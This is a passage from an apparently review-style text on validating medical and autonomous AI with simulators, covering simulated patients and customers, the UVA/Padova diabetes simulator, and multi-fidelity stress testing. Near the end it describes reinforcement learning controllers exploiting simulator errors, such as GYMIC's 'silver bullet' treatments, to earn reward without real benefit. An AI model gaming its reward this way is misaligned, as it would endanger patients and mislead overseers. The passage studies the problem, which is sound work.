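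*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a separate randomised trial, also found no benefit from ChatGPT. People judged how urgently a case needed care before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. This suggests that people can benefit from automated advice if the tool is designed for the task. But even when Ada gave correct advice to people whose first answer was wrong, they switched to the right answer in only 37% of cases.

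Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. The best models in Xia's 2026 study diagnosed about 98% of complete cases correctly, but the 2024 models also did well when given the complete scenario. Higher accuracy on complete cases therefore doesn't show whether people would now do better with a chatbot. A newer model might ask more questions or give clearer advice, but it would take another experiment with people to find out.

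Most tests of more recent systems have no human participants. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports an expanded replication with rewritten cases and no human participants, and argues that the test's format affects the measured failure rate. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated users to evaluate three triage chatbots, including one for respiratory screening in India.

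### How simulated users differ from people

The simulated users in Bean's experiment all came from one model and one set of instructions, so another simulator might have done better. Comparisons that include other simulators suggest the problem is wider. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 areas, including general health, mental health and nutrition. They summarised what each user wanted, then had seven kinds of simulated user pursue the same goals.

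Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the seven simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, while UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, averaged 90. Simulated users also disclosed more about themselves, expressed joy more often and gave more positive feedback. These differences make the chatbot's task easier because it receives more information and fewer complaints.

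A more detailed persona can make a simulated patient's messages longer, and so less like those of real users. Liu and colleagues ran three models first as "a human user" and then with a persona suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes. All three wrote more with the detailed persona, and GPT-5.2 went from 659 words to 2,102.

More evidence comes from customer service. In a benchmark called τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an AI agent for help with a flight or an online order, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes in a database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the customer's place on 165 tasks.

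The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The study's figures for GPT-4o suggest why:

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Quiet changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

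When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to try something else. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. On an overall index of similarity to human users, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.9. The highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with one another. The human customers were also role-playing from written instructions, so people with a real booking to save might have differed even more from the simulators.

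Simulators can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed the success rate by up to 9 points. The simulators were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. If the same is true in medicine, simulated testing will be least reliable for some of the patients a chatbot is most likely to misunderstand.

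Testing with real users doesn't fix a poor scoring rule either. Of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, the 451 participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those it had marked as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Bean and colleagues avoided some of this problem by scoring what the user decided to do, which matters more for a patient's safety than whether the right answer appeared in the chat.

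### Whether realism is enough

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and chatbots and found that communication and emotional expression varied widely. Their simulator is based on this behaviour and controls the medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen graders tried to distinguish its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing if half of the conversations were real.

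This is good evidence of realism, but it doesn't show that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones (predictive validity). A grader who reads only the conversation can't see what the patient left out. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice to 90% of patients who mention a key symptom and 30% of those who don't. If half of real patients mention it, the chatbot is right for 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of them. If 90% of simulated patients mention it, the chatbot is right for 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. The test would overestimate accuracy by 24 percentage points even if every simulated conversation looked real.

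The τ-bench comparison shows that a simulator can behave more like people without better predicting how often an agent succeeds with them. The table gives the average of each simulator's four scores for similarity to human behaviour, which run from 0 to 100, and the average gap between the agent's success rate with that simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty.

| Customer | Similarity of behaviour | Gap in success rate |
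|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 91.7 | 7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 12 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 33 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 20 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 59.4 | 9 points |

GPT-5.1 behaved more like a human customer than MiniMax-M2.5 did, but its success rates were much further from the human ones. Politeness and message length may affect the outcome less than which facts the customer provides. MiniMax-M2.5's success rates were closer to the human ones, but that is not enough reason to trust it, because its errors may happen to cancel out on these tasks.

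Other common checks are even weaker. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) compares simulated patients with three physicians playing patients and finds that GPT-4o matches them most closely. But physicians, unlike many patients, know which symptoms matter. The study also reports similar results when DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the patient, which is only mildly reassuring because both models may mention the same facts that a real patient would omit.

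Matos and colleagues also used their simulator to test how four language models judged urgency. In tests using 1,164 clinician-graded cases and five patient personas, communication style could significantly change the result. Xia found that style hardly affected diagnosis, but that study used single, complete messages and measured a different outcome, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

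Researchers would have to test the same chatbots with real patients and compare the outcomes to find out whether the simulator predicts real results. The 2,053 recorded conversations are not enough, because a new chatbot would ask different questions and the recordings do not contain the patients' answers to them. A credibility assessment would also have to consider how developers intend to use the simulator. A simulated patient that reveals a dangerous reply is useful even if real patients rarely trigger it, but an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads people needs much closer agreement with human results.

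Bean and colleagues recommend testing any health chatbot with people before it reaches the public. They paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. A developer could afford a study of this size before a major release, though simulated patients are still more practical for checking every new version.

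## Closed-loop tests on simulated physiology

A recorded conversation doesn't include a patient's answers to questions nobody asked. Similarly, if an AI system would have given a different dose from the one in a medical record, the rest of the record doesn't show how the patient would have responded to that dose. Developers of automated insulin delivery systems deal with this problem by testing them on simulated bodies.

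People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller, the program that sets the doses. Each dose affects later readings, which affect later doses, so engineers call the system a closed loop. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Glucose below 70 is hypoglycaemia, which can be fatal.

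### How an accurate forecast can lead to a dangerous dose

Suppose 10 g of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by the same amount. The patient takes insulin only with meals, always one unit per 10 g, so the effects cancel. A model that estimates both effects at 20 mg/dL would fit the records perfectly, because its two errors also cancel.

One day the patient misses lunch. Glucose is 200 mg/dL, and the controller uses the model to bring it down to 120:

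- Correct dose = (200 − 120) / 40 = 2 units
- Dose according to the model = (200 − 120) / 20 = 4 units
- Glucose after 4 units = 200 − 4 × 40 = 40 mg/dL

A glucose level of 40 mg/dL can cause a seizure, and a sensor fault could push glucose that low even with a perfect model. If the sensor reads 200 when the true level is 120, the controller gives 2 units of insulin and glucose falls to 40. A fault of this size in one reading out of 1,000 adds only 0.08 mg/dL to the sensor's average error.

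*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in a more realistic test. It compared two forecasters on ten virtual adults. One was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, trained on simulated records in which the adults took insulin by a standard formula. The other came from Loop, an open-source artificial pancreas with separate rules for the effects of food and insulin. The researchers tested both on held-out records, then used each one to guide a controller. After every meal, the controller tried 50 random doses in the forecaster and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

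| Measure | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out records, 30 minutes ahead | 11.57 mg/dL | 18.46 mg/dL |
| Error 4 hours ahead, for food and insulin in the usual proportions | 22.73 mg/dL | 48.69 mg/dL |
| Error 4 hours ahead, for other combinations | 62.83 mg/dL | 50.40 mg/dL |
| Median time in range when guiding the controller | 77.14% | 86.20% |

The LSTM was more accurate on the records at every interval up to four hours, but with it patients would have spent about 2.2 fewer hours a day in range and had more hypoglycaemia. When Lee and colleagues gave the LSTM inputs with food but no insulin, or insulin but no food, it underestimated the effect or even predicted the opposite.

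The researchers expect a network that learns the effects of food and insulin separately to eventually outperform hand-written rules. Their data were simulated, but a widely used set of real patients' records has the same close link between food and insulin. Developers can check for this error without a simulator by removing the food from a record and seeing whether the forecast falls.

### Evaluating a controller on records

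Many researchers nevertheless evaluate treatment controllers on records alone. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of controllers trained on patient records by reinforcement learning, which seeks the highest long-term reward. Forty-five relied on past data for evaluation, two used a simulator and three ran a prospective trial in people.

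Forty-three of the studies used data divided into regular time intervals, often four hours long. This can hide dangerous events, because glucose readings of 40 and 200 in the same interval average 120, which looks normal. It can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Frost and colleagues examined real intensive care records for pairs in which a glucose reading prompted a change of insulin within the same interval. In more than 70% of these pairs, dividing the data made the reading appear to follow the insulin change.

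The researchers then measured the consequences in a simulator with 30 virtual patients. A trained controller acted as the clinician and produced the records. They trained other controllers on these records and tested those controllers on the virtual patients. All the controllers trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician. Evaluation on the same processed records had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the controllers achieved.

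Evaluation on records was reasonably accurate when it kept the original timing, so past data can be useful for evaluation. But the test was probably easier than real life. Doctors often act on things they see but never write down, such as a patient who looks unwell, and the simulated clinician presumably had no such hidden information. The researchers also chose the times between decisions at random, whereas doctors check sick patients more often.

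### Inside the UVA/Padova simulator

Both experiments used versions of the type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe the original, which repeats four steps:

1. A simulated sensor produces a glucose reading that includes errors.
2. The controller under test chooses a dose.
3. A simulated pump delivers the dose under the skin.
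4. Equations calculate how food and insulin change the patient's glucose before the next reading.

The equations divide the body into compartments and track what flows between them. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the two main ones for glucose:

- Rate of change of Gp = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1 × Gp + k2 × Gt
- Rate of change of Gt = −Uid + k1 × Gp − k2 × Gt

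Gp is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange it quickly, and Gt is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. EGP is the glucose the body produces, mainly in the liver, and Ra is the glucose arriving from food. Uii is the constant amount used by the brain and red blood cells, Uid is the uptake that depends on insulin, and E is the amount lost in urine when glucose is high. The constants k1 and k2 set the rate of exchange between Gp and Gt.

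The model includes compartments for the stomach, the gut, and insulin under the skin, in the liver and in the blood. Insulin lowers glucose by reducing the body's own glucose production (EGP) and increasing insulin-dependent glucose use (Uid), both after a delay. These delays make control difficult, because a dose keeps working for hours and the controller can't remove insulin once it has been delivered.

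The model has 26 adjustable parameters, and each virtual patient is one set of values. The original simulator had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers had reliable data on how the parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes. To represent people with diabetes, they kept that variation and changed the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production, so the first virtual patients were partly an educated guess.

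The sensor model includes calibration errors, noise and the delay before glucose under the skin matches that in the blood. Kovatchev and colleagues compared it with 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Of the real sensors' errors, 2.3% were larger than 30 mg/dL, compared with 2.8% of the simulated errors. The model matches ordinary errors well, but this comparison provides little evidence about sensors that fail completely.

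The simulator also allows tests that would be unethical in people. In one, a faulty pump emptied its 300 units of insulin at the maximum rate. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a very insulin-sensitive virtual patient, but the same drop took more than two hours in a patient with low sensitivity. An alarm that sounds after an hour would come too late for the first patient.

### What the FDA accepted

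In January 2008, 15 years before its general guidance on simulation, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of artificial pancreas control strategies. That April, it allowed a human trial of one controller based only on simulated tests. The simulator did not replace human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and that it was "premature" to claim that the simulator had an FDA approval label.

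Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted both the 2008 simulator and its 2013 successor for single-meal scenarios only. Users could simulate several meals, but the results would be unrealistic because a virtual patient's response to insulin never changed.

Later papers often describe the acceptance too broadly. In *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021) write that the United States has approved the simulator as a replacement for clinical trials, a claim that contradicts what its developers say. Many AI studies also use Simglucose, an open-source Python version with 30 virtual patients, instead of the program that the universities submitted to the FDA. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, for instance, cites the FDA's decision to support an experiment on 20 Simglucose patients.

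### Comparison with real patients

The simulator's main practical success came soon after its acceptance. In *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus*, Cobelli, Maran and colleagues (2010) designed a controller entirely on the 300 virtual patients in less than six months, then tried it on 20 adults. Each adult spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic. The controller set insulin doses for 14.5 hours of one session, and the patient set them in the other under a doctor's supervision. The controller reduced night-time hypoglycaemia from 23 episodes to 5 and raised time in the overnight target range, which was narrower than usual, from 64% to 78%.

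These results show that a controller designed in simulation can work in people, at least for one night under supervision. They don't show that the simulator predicts how often harm occurs, and on that point the 2008 version did badly. Later trials found much more hypoglycaemia in patients than in virtual patients. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, compared both early versions with 96 glucose recordings taken after meals from 24 patients:

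| Measure | Patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, mg/dL | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Episodes of hypoglycaemia | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Time in hypoglycaemia | 4.04% | 2.52% | 6.22% |
| Episodes above 180 mg/dL | 72 | 61 | 67 |

The 2008 version's mean glucose was within 1 mg/dL of the real mean, but it produced only about half as many episodes of hypoglycaemia as occurred in reality. Checking average glucose alone would have missed this error. The 2013 version matched the number of episodes more closely but overestimated the time spent in hypoglycaemia by about half.

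Even these figures overstate the simulator's accuracy, because for each real recording Visentin gave 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin and kept the one whose glucose matched best. That virtual adult's ratio of carbohydrate to insulin differed from the patient's by 67% on average. No single virtual adult could match both dinner and breakfast for the same person. The comparison therefore shows that the virtual population contains realistic glucose curves, but not that the simulator could have predicted a particular patient's glucose after the next meal. *The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports the same comparison and concludes that the virtual patients represent the trial's population, which is a fair claim about the group but not about individuals.

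### What later versions added, and what is still missing

The 2013 version added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and made insulin's effect stronger when glucose is low. The stronger insulin effect helps explain why this version produced more hypoglycaemia. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, describe a version meant for whole days instead of single meals. This version varies insulin sensitivity over the day, adds the dawn phenomenon (a rise in glucose in the early morning), and updates the models of insulin and sensor errors.

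Not every user of the simulator has these improvements. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* used a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and no daily change in insulin sensitivity, and acknowledged that this limits what tests with several meals can show.

None of these upgrades covers exercise or illness. Exercise usually lowers the need for insulin and an infection usually raises it, so a controller could do well in the simulator and still give too much insulin before a run. Other software fills some of the gaps. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes a virtual population that includes exercise. *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator for in silico testing* (Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2018) connects the UVA/Padova model to a simulation of patients' treatment decisions.

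If a simulator doesn't model patients' behaviour, the tester has to choose how they behave. Lee and colleagues let their virtual patients misjudge carbohydrates by up to 20% and take insulin up to 15 minutes early or late. The test would be much harder if patients could also forget a dose altogether.

### Learned controllers in simulation

Most reinforcement learning controllers for insulin have been developed and tested on this one simulator, according to *GUIDE* (2026). That makes results easier to compare, but anything the simulator leaves out is also missing from the evidence for most of these controllers.

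The test conditions can also make a controller look safer. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) tested a controller that adapts to each patient, using 100 virtual adults in the latest version. Adaptation lowered the average risk from high and low glucose. However, the simulation gave the virtual patient sugar whenever glucose dropped below 70 mg/dL, then waited 15 minutes before giving any more. Doctors recommend much the same treatment, but a real patient may be asleep or may not notice the symptoms. The measured time in hypoglycaemia therefore depends partly on the assumption that patients always treat low glucose.

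Testers should also check the total insulin dose over several hours, not just the limit on each dose. The controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) makes a decision every three minutes over 44 simulated days. It can give at most 3 units at a time, and a short pause prevents rapid repeat doses. Without the pause, the cap would still allow 20 doses an hour, or 60 units, which is more than an average virtual adult uses in a day.

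Comparisons between simulated and real patients can also mislead. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) reports that its two controllers kept glucose in range at least 11.28% longer than controllers in clinical trials. Some of that advantage may come from virtual patients being easier to treat. A fairer comparison would run the trial controllers on the same virtual patients.

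### Searching for rare hypoglycaemia

The testbed study also points out that existing simulators omit rare adverse events outside a system's normal behaviour. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists some that simulations can include: missing sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and unreported meals.

Simulating ordinary days would produce few such events. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this:

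- Weight of a run = probability of its conditions in real life / probability of its conditions in the test
- Estimated risk = sum of the weights of the runs with hypoglycaemia / number of runs

Suppose patients take insulin for a meal and then skip the meal on 1% of days, and a tester makes this happen on 500 of 1,000 simulated days. Each of those 500 days has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If 100 of them end in hypoglycaemia and no other days do, the estimated risk is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would produce only two such events per 1,000 days on average.

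The study's search also adjusted its sampling as it ran. With the same number of runs, it found 2 to 10 times as many hypoglycaemic events as ordinary sampling, and the variance of its risk estimates was 2 to 4 times smaller. A tester would therefore need only a quarter to a half as many runs for the same precision. But the estimate is still only as accurate as the assumed frequency of missed meals. If patients miss meals on 3% of days, the risk in the example is 0.6%.

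Formal verification would go further by proving that a controller never causes hypoglycaemia under stated conditions. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), which proposes a language model as the controller, cites a 2017 verification of an insulin infusion controller. Any such proof applies to the equations used to model the patient, so it protects real patients only as far as their bodies follow those equations.

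### Patient models, benchmarks and exploited errors

Liventsev and colleagues distinguish two uses of a simulator. One is as a patient model, which should predict how real patients would respond to a treatment, so accuracy matters most. The other is as a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms, which does not need to be realistic. A benchmark should be hard enough to separate good algorithms from bad ones, and its workings should be clear enough for researchers to explain a failure.

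Their example of a good benchmark that would be a poor patient model is Virtu-ALS, a training program for emergency care. When a student breaks the standard protocol, the program records a mistake and doesn't carry out the action. Virtu-ALS can therefore test whether an algorithm has learned the protocol, but not whether a different treatment would have worked better.

Treating a benchmark result as a prediction about patients is risky, especially with reinforcement learning. The algorithm searches for whatever earns the highest reward, and it can earn that reward by exploiting an error in the simulator instead of finding a good treatment. Liventsev and colleagues describe this danger in GYMIC, a sepsis simulator based on a neural network trained on intensive care records. Some treatments appeared only a few times in the records, always with good outcomes. In GYMIC they became "silver bullets"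 that guaranteed recovery, although they could be very harmful to real patients.

Chance alone can create such errors. Suppose a simulator learns from 20 rare treatments, each given to three patients with a 50% chance of survival, and none of the treatments has any effect. For any one treatment, all three patients survive with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%. The probability that this happens for at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. An algorithm looking for the best treatment will then probably choose one whose patients survived by chance.

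The UVA/Padova simulator is less prone to this kind of error, because its equations describe known physiology instead of copying outcomes from a few patients. It still has errors that a controller could exploit. A controller trained on the 2008 version, which produced too little hypoglycaemia, might learn to keep glucose closer to 70 mg/dL than is safe. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in both early versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner. A controller could also learn to rely on this consistency, which real patients don't have.

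Developers could check whether a controller exploits flaws in its simulator by training it on one simulator and testing it on another with different equations, such as the one built at Cambridge University. If its advantage over a simple controller disappears, the controller probably learned something specific to the first simulator. Testing on new virtual patients from the same simulator is a weaker check, because they all share the same equations. If both simulators leave out exercise, good results on both would still not show how the controller performs when patients exercise.

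## Searching for failures with cheap and costly simulators together

A second simulator can reveal that a system has exploited an error in the first. It can also save computing time. In multi-fidelity validation, engineers search for dangerous situations on a fast, rough simulator and check them on a slow, realistic one. Muneer and colleagues recommend this for medical AI, but the experiments below involved vehicles, robots and simple games, not medical devices.

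### Falsification as a search for the smallest safety margin

To falsify a safety rule, a tester varies the disturbances a system might face until the system breaks the rule. Suppose a self-driving car is passing a motorway slip road and must stay at least 5 metres from the nearest car in its lane. The disturbances are the other cars' starting positions and speeds. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, turn rules of this kind into a number that shows how close a run came to breaking them:

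- Safety margin = smallest distance during the run − 5 metres
- Falsification = finding the disturbances that make the safety margin as small as possible

If the nearest car came as close as 7 metres, the margin is +2. If it came as close as 4.2 metres, the margin is −0.8 and the tester has a counterexample. When several rules apply, the overall margin is the smallest of their margins, so it is negative if the system breaks any of them.

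A margin guides the search better than a pass-or-fail result. If two runs pass with margins of 2 metres and 60 metres, the next test should resemble the first, which came closer to failing. For a lung nodule detector, the margin could be the model's confidence in a real nodule minus the threshold for an alert.

Shahrooei and colleagues choose each test by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict untried ones:

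1. The program runs some random tests, most of them on the cheap simulator.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts the margin for any disturbance and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The model assumes that the costly simulator's margin is a constant times the cheap simulator's margin, plus a gap that varies with the disturbance.
3. For each possible next test, it estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty about where the smallest margin lies. It divides this by the cost of the test and runs the test with the highest ratio.
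4. It adds the result to the model and repeats the process.

If a high-fidelity run would reduce the uncertainty five times as much as a low-fidelity run but takes 20 times as much computation, the program chooses the low-fidelity run.

The researchers tried this on five simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and three driving situations. Using two or three simulators instead of only the high-fidelity one reduced the computing time per confirmed failure by 2.7% to 70%. For the same number of runs, however, the high-fidelity simulator alone found more failures in four of the five tasks. Many failures on the lower-fidelity simulators did not occur on the high-fidelity one, so the method is useful mainly when computing time is scarce.

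In some tasks, the high-fidelity simulator posed a harder problem rather than a more realistic version of the same one. For example, it applied twice as much force to the cart or made the other drivers more aggressive. The experiment therefore shows that a search can combine related simulators, but provides little evidence about combining simulators with different levels of realism.

### How formal verification differs

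Formal verification uses a system's equations to check every case in a stated range, whereas a search checks only the cases it tries. Suppose a simple detector calculates a score of 3c − 2n, where c is a nodule's contrast and n is the image noise, and flags any score above 0.5. If contrast is at least 0.5 and noise is at most 0.4, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7. This proves that the detector flags every nodule in that range, even though the range contains infinitely many combinations of contrast and noise. The proof doesn't cover a scan with a noise level of 0.6, where the score could fall to 0.3.

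Neural networks are much harder to verify. Many of their units either pass a signal on or output zero, so 30 units can have more than a billion on-off combinations, and modern networks have millions of units or more. Verification programs use shortcuts to avoid checking every combination, but Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing methods could handle only a limited number of units or of varying input values.

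Bensalem and colleagues recommend starting with falsification and attempting a proof only when the search no longer finds errors. If a proof isn't feasible, developers should estimate reliability statistically from records of the system in operation. This order saves effort because a single counterexample shows that any proof attempt would fail.

Formal verification also requires a rule that can be written as mathematics, such as "the distance must stay above 5 metres". Nobody has an equation for which nodules a careful radiologist would find, so a rule that the detector must find all of them can't be written this way.

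### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, rather than the smallest safety margin, which may come from a situation that almost never happens. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, describe it as training an adversary, a program that chooses a disturbance at each step of a simulation. The adversary learns through reinforcement learning, with rewards for causing failures.

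If the disturbances are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of their probabilities:

- Probability of the sequence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T
- Logarithm of that probability = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

The second form suits reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards step by step. Each unlikely disturbance lowers the adversary's total reward, so the adversary gets the highest total by causing a failure through fairly ordinary events.

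Suppose an aircraft's collision warning system fails after either a sensor fault, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or three slightly late responses by the pilot, which each have a probability of 1 in 20. The three late responses together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, so they are 12.5 times as likely as the sensor fault. But a search for the smallest margin might report only the fault.

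Engineers have applied adaptive stress testing to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. Beard and Baheri point out that it can miss rare failures, keep returning to failures it has already found, and need more runs of a realistic simulator than is practical.

### Moving between two simulators during the search

Beard and Baheri's own method deals with these problems by letting the adversary switch between simulators. The system they tested was a piece on a 4 × 4 grid that always took the nearest unblocked step towards its goal. The adversary controlled a second piece and tried to collide with the first or block its way. In the costly simulator, some squares contained puddles, where a piece had a 20% chance of making its intended move. The cheap simulator left out the effect of the puddles.

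1. The adversary starts in the cheap simulator. It assumes at first that every move could earn the maximum reward, which encourages it to try new moves.
2. The program counts how often the adversary has tried each move in each position. After enough tries, it treats the outcome as known.
3. After ten known moves in a row, the adversary switches to the costly simulator and takes its estimates of the best moves with it.
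4. If it then makes five unknown moves in a row and the cheap simulator's outcome for the next move is also unknown, it goes back to the cheap simulator. The program copies what it has learned about the puddles into its model of the cheap simulator, so later searches there are more realistic.
5. Once the program knows every move on a path, it lowers the reward for the most important one. This pushes the adversary towards other ways of causing a failure.
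6. At the end, the program checks every failure against the costly simulator and discards any that could not happen there.

The researchers compared this with a similar method that used only the costly simulator, running 25 trials of each. Early in the search, the two-simulator method found about six times as many failures per sample, but this advantage disappeared once both methods had learned the grid. A large reward reduction in step 5 increased the number of failures found by up to 15%.

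The early advantage is the more important result for practical testing, because few testers could explore a realistic system completely. But the grid has at most 256 combinations of positions for the two pieces, and the method works only when a program can list every position and move. A program could not list every possible chest scan. The experiment also counted samples, not computing time, so it doesn't show how much time the method would save on a slow simulator.

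### Learning which details a simulator needs

Beard and Baheri chose by hand what the low-fidelity simulator would leave out. This is difficult in a commercial driving simulator with dozens of settings. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) had a program learn what to leave out. The program could change 16 settings, including shadows, viewing distance and the number of simulation steps per second. Their test car had a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and a neural network for recognising vehicles and people, and it braked when it predicted that an obstacle would come too close.

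1. The program picks one of eight types of accident and chooses its details, such as the vehicles' speeds.
2. It also chooses a value for each of the 16 settings.
3. It runs the same situation twice, once with the simulator's recommended settings and once with the chosen ones.
4. The chosen settings score a success if both runs agree on whether the car failed and the faster run stays within a time budget. The situation scores a success if the car fails under the recommended settings.
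5. The program updates its estimates and favours values that have worked well, while still trying others.

Step 5 uses Thompson sampling. The program keeps a range of plausible success rates for each value of a setting, draws one rate at random from each range, and uses the value with the highest draw. If "shadows off" has succeeded in 30 of 40 runs, its draws will mostly be close to 75%. A value with only two runs has a much wider range, so it will sometimes have the highest draw and be tried again.

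After 500 rounds, the researchers did 100 further runs for each time budget to test what the program had learned. The baseline used random situations and the recommended settings.

| Time budget, as a share of a full run | Runs that found a failure | Average run time, as a share of a full run | Failures found in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17% | 100% | 1 × |
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 9.3 × |
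| 30% | 74% | 25% | 18.0 × |
| 20% | 29% | 22% | 7.9 × |

The 18-fold gain has two sources. Choosing more dangerous situations raised the share of runs with a failure from 17% to 74%, a factor of about 4.4. Faster settings contributed another factor of 4. A tester who learned the dangerous situations but kept the recommended settings might have found about four times as many failures as the baseline, so comparing against that baseline overstates the case for faster simulation.

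The 18-fold gain is the best of three results, although the paper's conclusion calls it an average. The 40% time budget did much worse than the 30% budget. Chance during training is a likely reason, because a looser budget should not make failures harder to find. The learned settings also helped in two new types of accident, where starting with them found 50% to 100% more failures than learning from scratch.

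Schlichting and colleagues count agreement between the simulators as a success, which could favour settings that hide failures. If 17% of situations end in failure in the high-fidelity simulator, a low-fidelity simulator that never showed a failure would still agree with it 83% of the time. The program reduces this risk by moving towards more dangerous situations as it learns. But it turned off shadows under all three budgets, and a test without shadows can't reveal whether a car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

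### Predicting when two simulators will agree

A newer method chooses a simulator for each test by predicting whether the cheap one can be trusted. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) first ran 592 driving situations on both a cheap and a costly simulator and used the results to train a classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that the two simulators agree on whether the car fails. The search runs situations with a probability above 0.8 on the cheap simulator and all others on the costly one. It then combines and alters the most dangerous situations to create new ones.

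The researchers tested two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. They compared SimFusion with searches that used each simulator alone and searches that used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the costly simulator's safety scores. Every method had the same amount of time. The table includes only failures confirmed on the costly simulator, averaged over six searches.

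| Situation | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Changing lanes on a motorway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the costly simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It also found a wider range of failures. When the researchers grouped similar failures in the pedestrian test, SimFusion had found failures from 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the costly simulator alone.

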